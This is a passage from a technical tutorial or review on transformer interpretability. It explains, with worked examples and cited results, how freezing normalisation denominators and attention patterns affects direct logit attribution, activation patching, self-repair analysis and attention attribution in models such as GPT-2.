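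*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) uses this *direct effect* as the standard for judging direct logit attribution. Neither quantity includes how later layers respond to the removal. For example, Rushing and Nanda found in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that later layers partly compensate for a missing head, which is called self-repair.

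### A worked example

Take a residual stream with two entries, $(3, 4)$, which is the sum of two components, $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$. Use RMSNorm without a learned scale, and let the readout be the sum of the two normalised entries, so that $w = (1, 1)$. The denominator is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{3^2 + 4^2}{2}} = 3.536$$

and the readout is $7 / 3.536 = 1.980$. With the denominator frozen, the first component gets $3 / 3.536 = 0.849$ and the second gets $4 / 3.536 = 1.131$, which add up to the whole.

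Now remove the first component and recompute. The stream is $(0, 4)$, the denominator shrinks to 2.828, and the readout is $4 / 2.828 = 1.414$. It has fallen by only 0.566, because the smaller denominator makes the remaining component count for more. The gap between the two answers is

$$\text{DE}(c) - \frac{w \cdot c}{\sigma(r)} = w \cdot (r - c) \left( \frac{1}{\sigma(r)} - \frac{1}{\sigma(r - c)} \right)$$

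which here is $4 \times (0.283 - 0.354) = -0.283$. The error depends on how far the denominator moves and on how much the *other* components contribute to the readout.

Removing only the second component also lowers the readout by 0.566. Direct logit attribution therefore rates the second component a third more important than the first, even though removing either one has the same effect. The two removal effects add up to 1.131, far short of 1.980, so they can't serve as shares of the readout. Direct logit attribution divides up the score the model produced, and it is wrong only if read as a prediction of what removal would do.

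### The derivative term that freezing leaves out

The same gap appears in the derivative. Write the readout as $f(x) = w \cdot x / \sigma(x)$, where $\sigma(x)^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 / d$. The gradient of the denominator is $x / (d\sigma)$, so by the quotient rule, the slope of $f$ in the direction of a component $c$ is

$$\nabla f \cdot c \;=\; \frac{w \cdot c}{\sigma} - \frac{(w \cdot x)(x \cdot c)}{d\,\sigma^3} \;=\; f(x)\left[ \frac{w \cdot c}{w \cdot x} - \frac{x \cdot c}{\lVert x \rVert^2} \right]$$

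The first fraction in the brackets is the component's share of the readout, and the second is its share of the stream's squared length. Freezing the denominator drops the second fraction. In the example, the first component has 43% of the readout and 36% of the squared length, so the second fraction cancels most of the effect calculated with a frozen denominator. The result is the same for LayerNorm once the mean has been subtracted from each vector.

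This omission matters even when the change is small. If we shrink the first component by 1%, the frozen map predicts that the readout will drop by 0.0085, but it drops by only 0.0014. The omitted term is small only if the component is nearly perpendicular to the residual stream, or if the readout $f(x)$ is close to zero, as it can be for a difference between two logits. Freezing is also fairly accurate for a component whose share of the readout is much larger than its share of the squared length. This may be true of a head that writes specifically towards one answer, but not of one that adds a little to everything.

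Restoring the missing term doesn't necessarily help with a large change. This table compares the three answers for removing each component completely:

| Component removed | Frozen denominator | First-order gradient | Exact drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(3, 0)$ | 0.849 | 0.136 | 0.566 |
| $(0, 4)$ | 1.131 | −0.136 | 0.566 |
| Sum | 1.980 | 0.000 | 1.131 |

The gradient has the wrong sign for the second component. The gradient's estimates always sum to zero, because scaling the whole stream leaves the normalised vector unchanged. This is one reason some gradient methods freeze the denominator in the backward pass, as relevance patching does with its "LN-rule".

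### Components that act only through the denominator

A component can also change the readout while having zero direct logit attribution. If we add a third component, $(4, -4)$, to the stream in the example, its entries cancel in the readout, so its attribution is zero whatever the denominator is. But the stream becomes $(7, 0)$, which raises the denominator to 4.950 and lowers the readout from 1.980 to 1.414.

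GPT-2 has *confidence neurons* in its last MLP that write long vectors in directions that the unembedding maps almost to zero. When one of them fires, the denominator in the final LayerNorm grows and all the logits shrink together. The ranking of the tokens stays the same, but the model spreads its probability more evenly.

Baroni and colleagues tested this mechanism on GPT-2 Medium by replacing the activations of the three strongest confidence neurons, one neuron at a time, with their averages. The model's loss went up. They then repeated the test on a version of the model that they had retrained to work without normalisation, and the loss didn't change. The neurons had kept their large weights, but they no longer had a denominator to act on. An analyst who freezes the final denominator would therefore miss how GPT-2 regulates its confidence, and a direct logit attribution chart would not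 show the omission.

### Growth of the residual stream with depth

How much the denominator matters in a real model depends on the lengths of the residual stream and of each layer's output. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured these lengths in a range of models. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the stream's length grows by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, or nearly fivefold in total. Most of the other models also show long stretches of exponential growth, but the length falls in parts of some EleutherAI models, and the first token follows a different pattern.

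Heimersheim and Turner's favoured explanation is that normalisation makes old information hard to erase. To cancel a vector $v$ that an earlier layer wrote, a layer would have to write $-v$ at the right size. But the layer receives only the normalised stream, so it would have to predict the denominator. It is easier to write new information slightly larger than the old, which makes the old information relatively small. The OV matrices of GPT-2 XL grow with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs, which is consistent with this explanation. They say that they do not fully understand the mechanism.

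Because of this growth, a vector that a head writes at layer 5 has only about a fifth of its original strength when layer 41 reads it, even if nothing alters it in between. Tracing effects between layers therefore requires the denominator from the layer that reads the vector. Leaving the denominators out, or using one average for the whole model, would greatly exaggerate the influence of early layers on late ones.

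The stream's growth is also evidence that the omitted derivative term isn't negligible. Heimersheim and Turner calculated that the stream would grow much more slowly if the layers' outputs were uncorrelated with it. So the outputs must point partly along the stream, which gives them a positive share of its squared length. At 4.5% growth per layer, removing the latest layer's output shrinks the denominator by about 4% and scales everything else up by 4.5%. If everything else gives a token a logit of 20, the removal adds 0.9 to that logit, which direct logit attribution leaves out.

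### How far off is direct logit attribution?

Baroni and colleagues compared direct logit attribution with the exact direct effect of each attention head in GPT-2 Small on the logit of the correct next token, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The average absolute error was 49% of the average absolute direct effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 66%. In a copy of the model they had fine-tuned with its normalisation intact, the figure was 58%.

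An error of 49% is large for such a common tool, but it doesn't mean that every head is off by half. The measure divides one average by another, so the heads with the largest errors dominate it. The measure also applies to single logits. A change in the denominator rescales all the logits by the same factor (apart from their offsets), and some of that change cancels when one logit is subtracted from another. Attributions of logit differences, which many circuit studies use, may therefore have a smaller error.

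### Removing normalisation from GPT-2

Another way to test how much a model needs its varying denominators is to remove them. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced the denominators of GPT-2 Small with constants estimated from 16 prompts. This is much cruder than freezing them for one prompt, because the same constant is used across different positions and texts. He had reason to hope it might work, since the denominator varies little between prompts except at the first token and the end-of-text token. He initially gave those two cases a separate constant, then later removed the exception.

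Replacing all the denominators at once broke the model. Its cross-entropy loss (a measure of how little probability it gives to the actual next token) became undefined or stayed far above 20, whereas guessing uniformly over the vocabulary gives 10.8. Replacing them one at a time, with some training after each step, worked. The training used about 500 million tokens and took about two hours on one GPU. The best resulting model had a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, compared with 2.966 for a control fine-tuned in the same way but with normalisation. On The Pile, a more varied collection of text, the losses were 2.900 and 2.850. Heimersheim estimates that a difference of 0.05 is equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 million parameters to 93 million.

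Baroni and colleagues, a group that includes Heimersheim, extended this to all four sizes of GPT-2. They added a training penalty that pushes the denominators at different positions towards the same value. These are the losses on a version of The Pile without the sequences that contain tokens absent from OpenWebText:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned, with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned, without LayerNorm |
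|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

The middle column is the fairer baseline, because fine-tuning on OpenWebText raises the loss on this dataset even when LayerNorm is kept. Compared with that baseline, removing LayerNorm increases the loss by about 0.06 in the two smaller models and by less than 0.02 in the two larger ones. Training for longer did not eliminate the difference.

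GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm fails on some unusual text, which the average does not show. On the unfiltered Pile, its mean loss was 130, compared with 2.44 for the original model. Its median loss was 1.09, compared with 1.01, so a small number of sequences caused the high mean. In some passages of computer code, the loss on a single token exceeded a million. Losses this large are possible because the model lacks the final normalisation, which limits the length of the vector that reaches the unembedding and therefore the size of the logits. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) describes a variant that fades out the internal normalisation layers and keeps the last one, with losses in the same range. That variant still has the denominator that direct logit attribution freezes.

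Heimersheim takes this as evidence that freezing denominators in ordinary models "probably does not obscure important model behaviour", although he adds that the original model does not work at all with constant denominators until it has been fine-tuned. His argument shows that a model about as good as GPT-2 can work without varying denominators, but GPT-2 itself may still use them, since fine-tuning could have replaced whatever they did. The original model's failure with constant denominators is equally weak evidence against freezing, because an analyst who freezes the denominators on one prompt keeps the correct value at every position.

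The retrained models seem to work differently from the originals. In ordinary GPT-2 Medium, the residual stream at the first token has a length of about 3,600, close to ten times that of other tokens. In the version without LayerNorm, it stays between about 300 and 500. The share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention also fell, from 55% to 45%. The retrained models are also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions, a measure of how evenly they spread probability, dropped from 2.86 to 2.53. The disabled confidence neurons may explain part of this, but Baroni and colleagues suspect other causes too. They recommend caution in using the retrained models as stand-ins for the originals. In slides for a later conference version, retitled *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, they list as an open question whether the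 method works beyond GPT-2 XL and Pythia.

Direct logit attribution has no error in a model without LayerNorm, because the map from the final residual stream to the logits is affine. The result for attribution patching was more surprising, since there was reason to expect its gradient estimate to improve without LayerNorm. Nanda had found that the estimate worked well for the outputs of individual heads but badly for whole residual streams, and had attributed much of this to LayerNorm. With LayerNorm, a patch is small only relative to the rest of the stream, so replacing the entire stream is never a small change.

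Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 prompts of the "Mary" and "John" type, patching the residual stream before each layer of GPT-2 Small. They summed the absolute errors at each layer and compared the model without LayerNorm to the fine-tuned control. The average improvement was −0.026, with a standard deviation across layers of 0.082, so there was no improvement. The two results are compatible because only the final normalisation stands between a component and its direct effect. A patch to the residual stream also passes through the attention and MLP nonlinearities of every later layer, which remain after LayerNorm is removed.

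## Freezing the attention pattern and comparing it with exact attention

On a prompt of 20 tokens, GPT-2 small computes 500 normalisation denominators, one per position at each normalisation layer, and 30,240 attention weights, because each head computes a weight for every pairing of a position with itself or an earlier one. The attention weights also matter more to an explanation, because they determine which earlier positions a head reads. For some behaviours, such as induction (continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the prompt) and answering multiple-choice questions, much of what needs explaining is where the heads attend.

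### Three parts of a change

Suppose an intervention changes both what a head reads and where it attends. Let $A_j$ be the head's weight on position $j$, let $v_j = W_O W_V \tilde{x}_j$ be the vector it copies from there, and let $\Delta$ mark the difference between the perturbed run and the recorded one. The change in the head's output is then exactly

$$\Delta h = \underbrace{\sum_j A_j\, \Delta v_j}_{\text{values}} + \underbrace{\sum_j \Delta A_j\, v_j}_{\text{pattern}} + \underbrace{\sum_j \Delta A_j\, \Delta v_j}_{\text{interaction}}$$

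Freezing the pattern sets every $\Delta A_j$ to zero, so only the first sum remains.

For example, a head might attend to two positions with scores 2 and 0 and values 1 and −1. The softmax weights are 0.881 and 0.119, so the output is 0.762. A perturbation lowers the first score to 0 and the first value to 0.5. The weights become equal and the output becomes −0.250, an exact change of −1.012. The frozen estimate is the value term, 0.881 × (−0.5) = −0.440. The pattern term is −0.762, because 0.381 of the weight moves from a position with value 1 to a position with value −1. The interaction term is (−0.381) × (−0.5) = +0.190.

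The first-order gradient estimate is −0.860. It includes the whole value term but only −0.420 of the pattern term, because the softmax gradient is small when one weight is already close to 1 (saturation). It also omits the interaction, because that term is a product of two changes. These two errors have opposite signs, so they partly cancel.

Here is the same head under this perturbation and three others:

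| Change at the first position | Exact | Frozen pattern | Pattern term | Interaction | First-order gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 2 → 0, value 1 → 0.5 | −1.012 | −0.440 | −0.762 | 0.190 | −0.860 |
| Value 1 → 0.5 | −0.440 | −0.440 | 0 | 0 | −0.440 |
| Score 2 → 0 | −0.762 | 0 | −0.762 | 0 | −0.420 |
| Score 2 → 0, value 1 → 1.2 | −0.662 | 0.176 | −0.762 | −0.076 | −0.244 |

If the second and third rows were the effects of two upstream components, a frozen analysis would rank the second-row component higher and give the third-row component no effect, although the third-row component matters more. In the last row, the frozen estimate has the wrong sign because the perturbation makes the first position more useful to read, but the head mostly stops attending to it.

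Attention weights always sum to one, so any weight one position loses goes to others, and the pattern term depends only on how the values differ between positions. A frozen pattern is therefore accurate if little weight moves, or if it moves between positions whose values affect the output in much the same way.

The interaction belongs to neither the values nor the pattern alone. If we had frozen the pattern from the perturbed run instead, the value term would have been 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.250, which includes the interaction. To get two terms that sum to the total, an analyst can average each term over the two orders of changing the values and the pattern, which gives −0.345 for the values and −0.666 for the pattern.

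### Running the comparison on a model

For a single head, the split needs no extra experiments. Record the weights and values in the baseline run and in the exact run, and put them into the formula. To find out how much frozen patterns change the model's final output, we need two more runs:

| Run | Intervention | Attention patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | Computed and recorded |
| Exact | Applied | Recomputed and recorded |
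| Frozen | Applied | Copied from the baseline run |
| Pattern only | None | Copied from the exact run |

Each effect is a run's output minus the baseline output. The interaction is the exact effect minus both the frozen effect and the pattern-only effect. In a model with many layers, this remainder also contains nonlinear effects from MLPs and denominators, which the model recomputes in every run. They are best left free here, because freezing them too would make it impossible to tell which frozen quantity caused an error. The patterns must have the same shape in every run, so prompts that replace each other need the same number of tokens. As a check on the code, copying the baseline patterns into a run without the intervention should reproduce the baseline output.

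A researcher can then compare the exact and frozen effects by size, sign and ranking. The difference in size shows how much of the effect depends on rerouting, and the sign shows whether the frozen effect at least has the right direction. If the goal is to find important components, the researcher can repeat both runs for each candidate and compare the rankings. The top of the ranking matters most, because two methods can agree across hundreds of negligible components and still disagree about the few that end up in the explanation.

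The choice of heads to freeze determines what the comparison tests. Freezing every head downstream of the intervention, at every position, tests whether any rerouting matters. Patterns upstream cannot change, so freezing them does nothing. Freezing attention only at the last position tests whether the rerouting happens where the answer is read off. Freezing a single head tests whether that head's rerouting is necessary, but a small effect is ambiguous because another head may reroute in its place. Freezing every head except one shows how much of the effect that head's rerouting can produce alone.

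### Whole-state patches and learned directions

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, ran exact and frozen versions of the same interventions at thousands of locations. They wanted to explain a puzzle about methods that search for the part of the residual stream that holds a concept. One such method, *distributed alignment search* (DAS), learns a direction $d$ and patches only the component along it. If $h_b$ is the residual stream vector on one input and $\Delta$ is its difference from the vector on a second input, the patched vector is

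$$h_b + d\,(d \cdot \Delta)$$

In published results, patching this one component often changes the output more than *whole-state patching*, which replaces the entire vector.

Tanyel and Ayvaz studied 90 tasks in fourteen models without instruction tuning from the GPT-2, Pythia, SmolLM2, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, ranging from 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The main comparison with frozen attention covers 78 of the tasks in the six smallest models, which have up to 1 billion parameters. The tasks include subject–verb agreement, grammatical constructions such as the choice between "any" and "some", facts about cities, film reviews, and the "Mary" and "John" prompts. Each task pairs inputs that call for different next tokens. They measured how far a patch moves the log odds from the first input's answer towards the second's, divided by the effect of swapping the whole input.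 They patched one position at a time at every second layer, once letting the attention patterns change and once holding every downstream pattern at its value on the unpatched input.

Freezing the attention pattern kept 0.90 of the effect of whole-state patching, with effects summed over 18,221 locations. This is the best large-scale support for frozen patterns so far, but two features of the experiment make the figure higher than it would be for an arbitrary intervention. The locations include the last position after the final layer, where no attention remains to freeze and whole-state patching always has the full effect of swapping the input. Many of the paired inputs also differ by only a word or two in the same template, so the attention patterns are less likely to change. And because the figure is a ratio of sums, freezing could remove most of a small effect at some locations without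 changing the figure much.

For learned directions, by contrast, freezing removed 0.39 of their summed effect and 0.58 of their excess over whole-state patching. Freezing only the last position's attention removed 0.43 of the excess, so most of the rerouting happened there. At 4,300 locations, the learned direction changed the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, either alone or combined with a patch to one other part of the sentence. Tanyel and Ayvaz call these effects *off-route* because the model itself passes little or nothing through these locations. Most were small, with a median of 0.04 times the effect of swapping the input, and freezing removed 0.75 of their sum.

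Patching part of a vector can redirect attention even when patching the whole vector doesn't. Let $a$ be the gradient of a head's attention score with respect to the patched vector. To first order, whole-state patching changes the score by $a \cdot \Delta$, while patching along a unit direction $d$ changes it by $(a \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$. If $a$ and $\Delta$ are perpendicular, the two inputs don't differ along $a$, and the first-order change from whole-state patching is zero. But patching along a direction $d$ halfway between $a$ and $\Delta$ moves the vector along $a$ by half the length of $\Delta$, which changes the score by $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a \rVert \lVert \Delta \rVert$. If $\lVert a \rVert \lVert \Delta \rVert$ is 10, the score rises by 5, which is enough to raise an attention weight from 0.01 to 0.60.

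This account works well for the first layer that reads the patched vector, but the largest rise in attention often came in a later layer. The formula was also no better than simple measures, such as the size of $\Delta$, at predicting where effects would run through attention. DAS finds such directions because it is usually trained with a cross-entropy loss, which keeps rewarding a larger effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained it to match the effect of whole-state patching, most of the excess disappeared.

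They give several examples from Qwen2.5-0.5B. Every row of this table except the last uses the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is", paired with a negative version. The last row uses "I heard the doctor use the word vaccination and I felt very". The whole-state column allows for a simultaneous patch to one other part of the sentence.

| Patched location | Whole state | Learned direction | Learned direction, attention frozen |
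|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Last position, after the final layer | 1.00 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| Second "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.048 | 0.006 |
| "very", layer 12 | about 0 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

At "cherished", almost the entire learned effect depends on the last word attending more to the verb. With attention frozen, the learned direction has about the same effect as the whole state. But an inflated effect doesn't always depend on attention. It can't after the final layer, because no attention follows, and the effect at "very" is off-route but remains when attention is frozen.

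The effect of freezing also depends on the task. Freezing removed 0.57 to 0.72 of the learned effect, depending on the model, in tasks about negative polarity (such as "any" and "some") and filler–gap constructions (such as questions that move a phrase to the front), but only 0.16 to 0.26 in agreement tasks. Tanyel and Ayvaz also mapped four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on three grammatical tasks and found similar shares, though they consider this too few tasks for a statistical test.

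A frozen analysis that passes a test with whole-state patches can therefore still fail for a learned intervention at the same location. For other interventions, knowing whether they are learned or constructed is not enough to predict whether freezing will work. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite work by Cheng and colleagues (2026) that steered models with a vector that controls refusals, where freezing all attention scores reduced performance by only 8.83%.

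### Changing values and routes separately

Running the value and pattern terms as separate interventions can also show a head's function. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs et al., 2026) does this for *attention sinks*, positions that draw a large share of attention from many others. A sink might hold information that many positions use, or it might be a harmless place to attend when a head has no useful output, since the softmax forces the weights to sum to one. The two kinds look the same in an attention pattern.

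The value intervention replaces the vector that the head copies from the sink and keeps the layer's pattern fixed. If $v_s$ is the sink's value and $v'_s$ its replacement, the head's output at position $i$ changes by exactly $A_{is}(v'_s - v_s)$, which is the value term of the decomposition. The routing intervention keeps all the values, sets the weight on the sink to zero and scales up the remaining weights to sum to one. The resulting change in the head's output is a pattern term for a new pattern that the experimenter chose.

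They first trained a small one-head model on random vectors. The head had to cancel some of the vectors and add nothing to the others. It learned to put 99.3% of its attention on a fixed first token when it should add nothing, and 1.2% otherwise. The vector it copied from this token had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.9 for ordinary tokens.

| Intervention on the sink | Task error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.019 |
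| Set its value to zero | 0.019 |
| Give it an ordinary token's value | 0.500 |
| Remove attention to it | 0.144 |

With the pattern frozen, this sink contributes almost nothing to the output, and an attribution that traces values would rank it last. But removing attention to it makes the error nearly eight times larger, because the sink matters only through its effect on the pattern. Without the sink's 99.3% of the weight, the remaining weights grow about 140-fold, and the head adds ordinary vectors where it should have added nothing.

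In a second toy task, every position had to add a transformed copy of one selected token. Both layers of the trained model attended strongly to that token, with average weights of 93% and 97%. Zeroing the token's value or removing attention to it was harmful in either layer. To find out which layer carried the content, Fesser and colleagues held each layer's attention pattern fixed and replaced the selected token's value with one from another example. In the second layer, the output changed to match the other example's token, and the error measured against that target fell from 1.91 to 0.23. In the first layer, the error fell only to 1.87, which indicates that the two layers did different jobs despite their similar attention patterns.

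Fesser and colleagues found both kinds of sink in pretrained vision transformers, including DINOv2. Some sinks behaved like the first toy model. Zeroing their values changed the final representations little, whereas giving them ordinary values or removing attention to them did more damage. Others supplied a substantial vector to many positions. Replacing that vector with its counterpart from another image had a much smaller effect than replacing it with an ordinary value, so it carried mostly the same content for every image. Language models may use their sinks differently. Fesser and colleagues also caution that removing a dominant attention weight can disrupt other computations, so they treat this intervention as a test of whether the sink is necessary.

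### Self-repair

In an exact run, later components can cancel part of an intervention's effect, which is called self-repair. When Wang and colleagues ablated the heads that copy the name on the "Mary" prompts, other heads partly took over. McGrath and colleagues (2023) ablated whole layers on a dataset of factual statements and named the phenomenon the *Hydra effect*.

Rushing and Nanda measured it for individual heads on ordinary training text. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and recorded the change in the logit of the correct next token. They compared this with the change in the head's own direct effect, which is what the head itself adds to that logit:

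$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in the later layers of several model families, on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. Ablating a head still lowers the logit on average, so the repair is incomplete. Its size varies so much that no single percentage describes it. For one head in Pythia-410M, the loss of the head's direct effect barely predicted how much the logit would change on a given token. Sometimes the repair was larger than what the ablation removed, and the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda had expected ablating single heads to give cleaner results than McGrath and colleagues got from ablating whole layers, but it did not.

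Self-repair has several sources. The simplest is the final normalisation denominator, which often shrinks after an ablation and so scales up the other components' contributions. Suppose the logit is 15 and the head's direct effect is 0.5. If the smaller denominator scales the remaining 14.5 up by 2%, the logit falls by only 0.21, so the denominator offsets more than half the loss without any response from attention or an MLP. Rushing and Nanda found a clear example in one Pythia-160M head. The denominator shrank on 91% of the head's most important tokens when they replaced its output with its output on unrelated text, and on all of them when they set its output to zero. They estimate that the denominator accounts for a substantial share of the self-repair they measured, possibly 30%.

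MLPs are another source. Some of their neurons write in the opposite direction to an earlier head's output, and they write less when that head is removed. Rushing and Nanda found that a sparse set of neurons does most of this *anti-erasure*, and that the set changes from prompt to prompt.

Attention heads can work in a similar way. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studies GPT-2 small on the "Mary" prompts after ablating the three main heads that copy the name. Two *negative heads*, which lower the logit of a name the model is already about to predict, account for 39% of the self-repair. They attend to "Mary" partly because the earlier heads wrote "Mary" into the residual stream at the last position. Without that signal, they attend to "Mary" less and so suppress it less. Other backup heads help by a different mechanism, which also involves a change in where they attend.

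### How freezing hides self-repair

Suppose the copying heads raise the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" by 3, and a negative head with an attention weight of 0.6 on "Mary" lowers it by 1.5. When we ablate the copying heads in the exact run, the negative head's weight on "Mary" falls to 0.2, so it lowers the logit difference by only 0.5. The logit difference therefore drops by 2, because it loses 3 from the copying heads and regains 1 from the negative head. With the pattern frozen, the negative head still lowers the logit difference by 1.5, so the drop is 3.

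The frozen result overstates the ablation's effect on the model, while the exact result understates what the copying heads contribute in the intact model. Neither number is wrong in itself, but an analyst who has only one can easily mistake it for the other. If an exact ablation has little effect, the component may be unimportant, or later components may be compensating for it. A frozen run can help distinguish these cases, because if the effect is small there too, compensation through attention patterns is not the explanation.

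Freezing attention patterns hides only the repair that involves a change in attention. The normalisation denominators and MLPs can still compensate if the model recomputes them. Rushing and Nanda separated the denominator's share by freezing the outputs of all downstream components, once with the denominator free and once with it frozen. The same method can be extended to attention by ablating the component first with everything recomputed, then with patterns frozen, then with patterns and denominators frozen, and finally with the MLP outputs frozen as well. The change at each step measures the contribution of the response that was just frozen, although its size can depend on the order of the steps.

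This procedure shows the kind of response but not which components produce it. To find them, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ablates a chosen set of components and then measures the effect of ablating each of the others. Components whose ablation now has a larger effect than it would in the intact model are candidate backups. Ablating components one at a time in the intact model can miss them, because a backup may contribute little until the components it backs up are ablated.

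Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that self-repair is a special response to damage. They studied four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judge statements true or false, and found one or two MLP neurons in each that account for 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, they moved their activations in steps from the value for one statement to the value for a matching statement with the opposite answer. If $\lambda$ runs from 1 (the original value) to −1 (the opposite one), the contribution of a later unit $r$ to the verdict is close to a straight line:

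$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of 81 later units that the neurons could influence. It was negative for 52 of them, meaning that they oppose the neurons' signal. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the values at the settings in between with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. On this account, a unit with a negative slope already opposes the signal in the intact model, and deleting the signal only removes what the unit was opposing. In GPT-2 small's circuit for the "Mary" prompts, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach showed the same linear relationship, all with negative slopes.

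Ahmad and colleagues find that changes in the denominator explain at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, far less than the 30% that Rushing and Nanda give as possible. The two figures are hard to compare because Rushing and Nanda measured the logit of the next token in ordinary text, whereas Ahmad and colleagues measured a difference between answers. Ahmad and colleagues also chose their units because they promote or suppress words for truth and falsity.

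If the straight-line account is right, a gradient taken through the attention pattern could estimate much of the repair from a single run. A gradient taken with the pattern frozen would still omit whatever part of the slope comes from changes in attention. The straight line holds between the two natural values of the activation, but the response levels off when the intervention pushes the activation beyond them.

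## Explaining the attention pattern that was frozen

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic describe two cases in which frozen attention patterns hid the part of the computation that mattered most. In one, they gave the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" and built an attribution graph of its prediction, "Sally". Most nodes in such a graph are *features*, directions in the model's activations that a separately trained sparse network picks out and that researchers can often match to a concept. The graph ran straight from "Sally" features on the earlier word "Sally" to the output. It shows that the model copied the word from earlier in the text, but not why it copied "Sally" rather than another word there, such as "visiting" or "sad".

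Small attention-only models solve this problem with an induction head, which attends to "Sally" because the word before it, "Aunt", matches the current word. If Claude does something similar, the matching happens in QK circuits, and the graph holds their result fixed.

The second prompt was a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature active on the tokens after "(B)", with no step in which the model recognised 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues investigated manually and found three features that respond to correct answers in multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features were crucial, but the graph couldn't show how they influenced attention. The researchers report that this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless" on many prompts.

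### Splitting the score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use the bilinear form of the attention score to split it into pairs of features. They get the features from *sparse autoencoders*, networks that learn to rebuild the residual stream at one layer from a small number of active features. At query position $i$ and key position $j$, this gives

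$$x_i = \sum_a f_a u_a + b + e_i \qquad\quad x_j = \sum_c g_c u_c + b + e_j$$

Here $f_a$ and $g_c$ are the strengths of the active features, $u_a$ and $u_c$ are their directions, $b$ is a constant offset, and $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the parts that the autoencoder misses. Multiplying out the score gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \Big( \underbrace{\sum_{a,c} f_a\, g_c\; u_a^{\top} W_{QK}\, u_c}_{\text{feature pairs}} \;+\; \text{terms with } b \;+\; \text{terms with } e \Big)$$

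This is a *QK attribution*. Its terms add up to the recorded score if the analyst first passes each vector through the normalisation layer with its denominator frozen. The terms with $b$ can also be informative, since a large term between the query-side offset and a key-side feature means that the head tends to attend to that feature whatever the current token is.

The factor $u_a^{\top} W_{QK}\, u_c$ contains only weights. As *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out, it describes a potential interaction, and the activations on a prompt determine how much it contributes to the score. With 100 active features at each position, one head has 10,000 feature pairs for a single pair of tokens, so analysts sort them by size and read the largest.

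### Finding the heads that mattered

The analyst also needs to know which heads to look at. Kamath and colleagues compute each head's share of each edge in the graph, which they call its *head loading*. The original graphs make this difficult, because an edge can span many layers. Suppose two features in GPT-2 small are five layers apart. At each layer, information can pass through one of 12 heads or stay in the residual stream, so there are $13^5 = 371{,}293$ routes, not counting the different token positions along the way.

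They avoid this by placing features at every layer as checkpoints. Each edge then crosses one layer, and no edge passes through a chain of heads. The edge is the sum of a part through attention, a part through the MLP and a part that stays in the residual stream. For a source feature with activation $a_s$ and direction $v_s$ at position $j$, and a target feature with activation $a_t$ and direction $v_t$ at position $i$, the loading of head $h$ is

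$$a_s\, a_t\, \big(v_t^{\top} W_{OV}^{h}\, v_s\big)\, A_{ij}^{h}$$

The attention weight $A_{ij}^h$ is still frozen here. This is harmless for this purpose because the loading only describes what the head carried, and the QK attribution then explains why the head attended to position $j$.

Kamath and colleagues tried three kinds of checkpoint. With two of them (autoencoders on attention outputs, and trained substitutes for attention layers), reconstruction errors accumulated from layer to layer until they dominated the attributions. They settled on the third, autoencoders for the residual stream, although with these the effects through the MLPs are no longer linear. In the original graphs, those effects are linear because each MLP is replaced by a *transcoder*, a sparse network trained to reproduce the MLP's output from its input. With residual stream autoencoders, the original MLP stays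 between one checkpoint and the next, and the edge through it is a gradient taken at the recorded input. Kamath and colleagues warn that these attributions may be uninterpretable or specific to one prompt.

### Steering where a head attends

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that moved "Sally" to the final "Aunt" attended to "Sally" both because it was a name and because it was the name of an aunt or uncle. To test this, Kamath and colleagues chose heads with high loadings between the two tokens, roughly 3–10% of all heads, and rescaled the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally" only inside those heads' QK circuits. The vectors that the heads copied still contained the features, so any effect had to begin with a change in where the heads attended. Removing the features eliminated the induction, and the model predicted generic names for aunts instead of "Sally".

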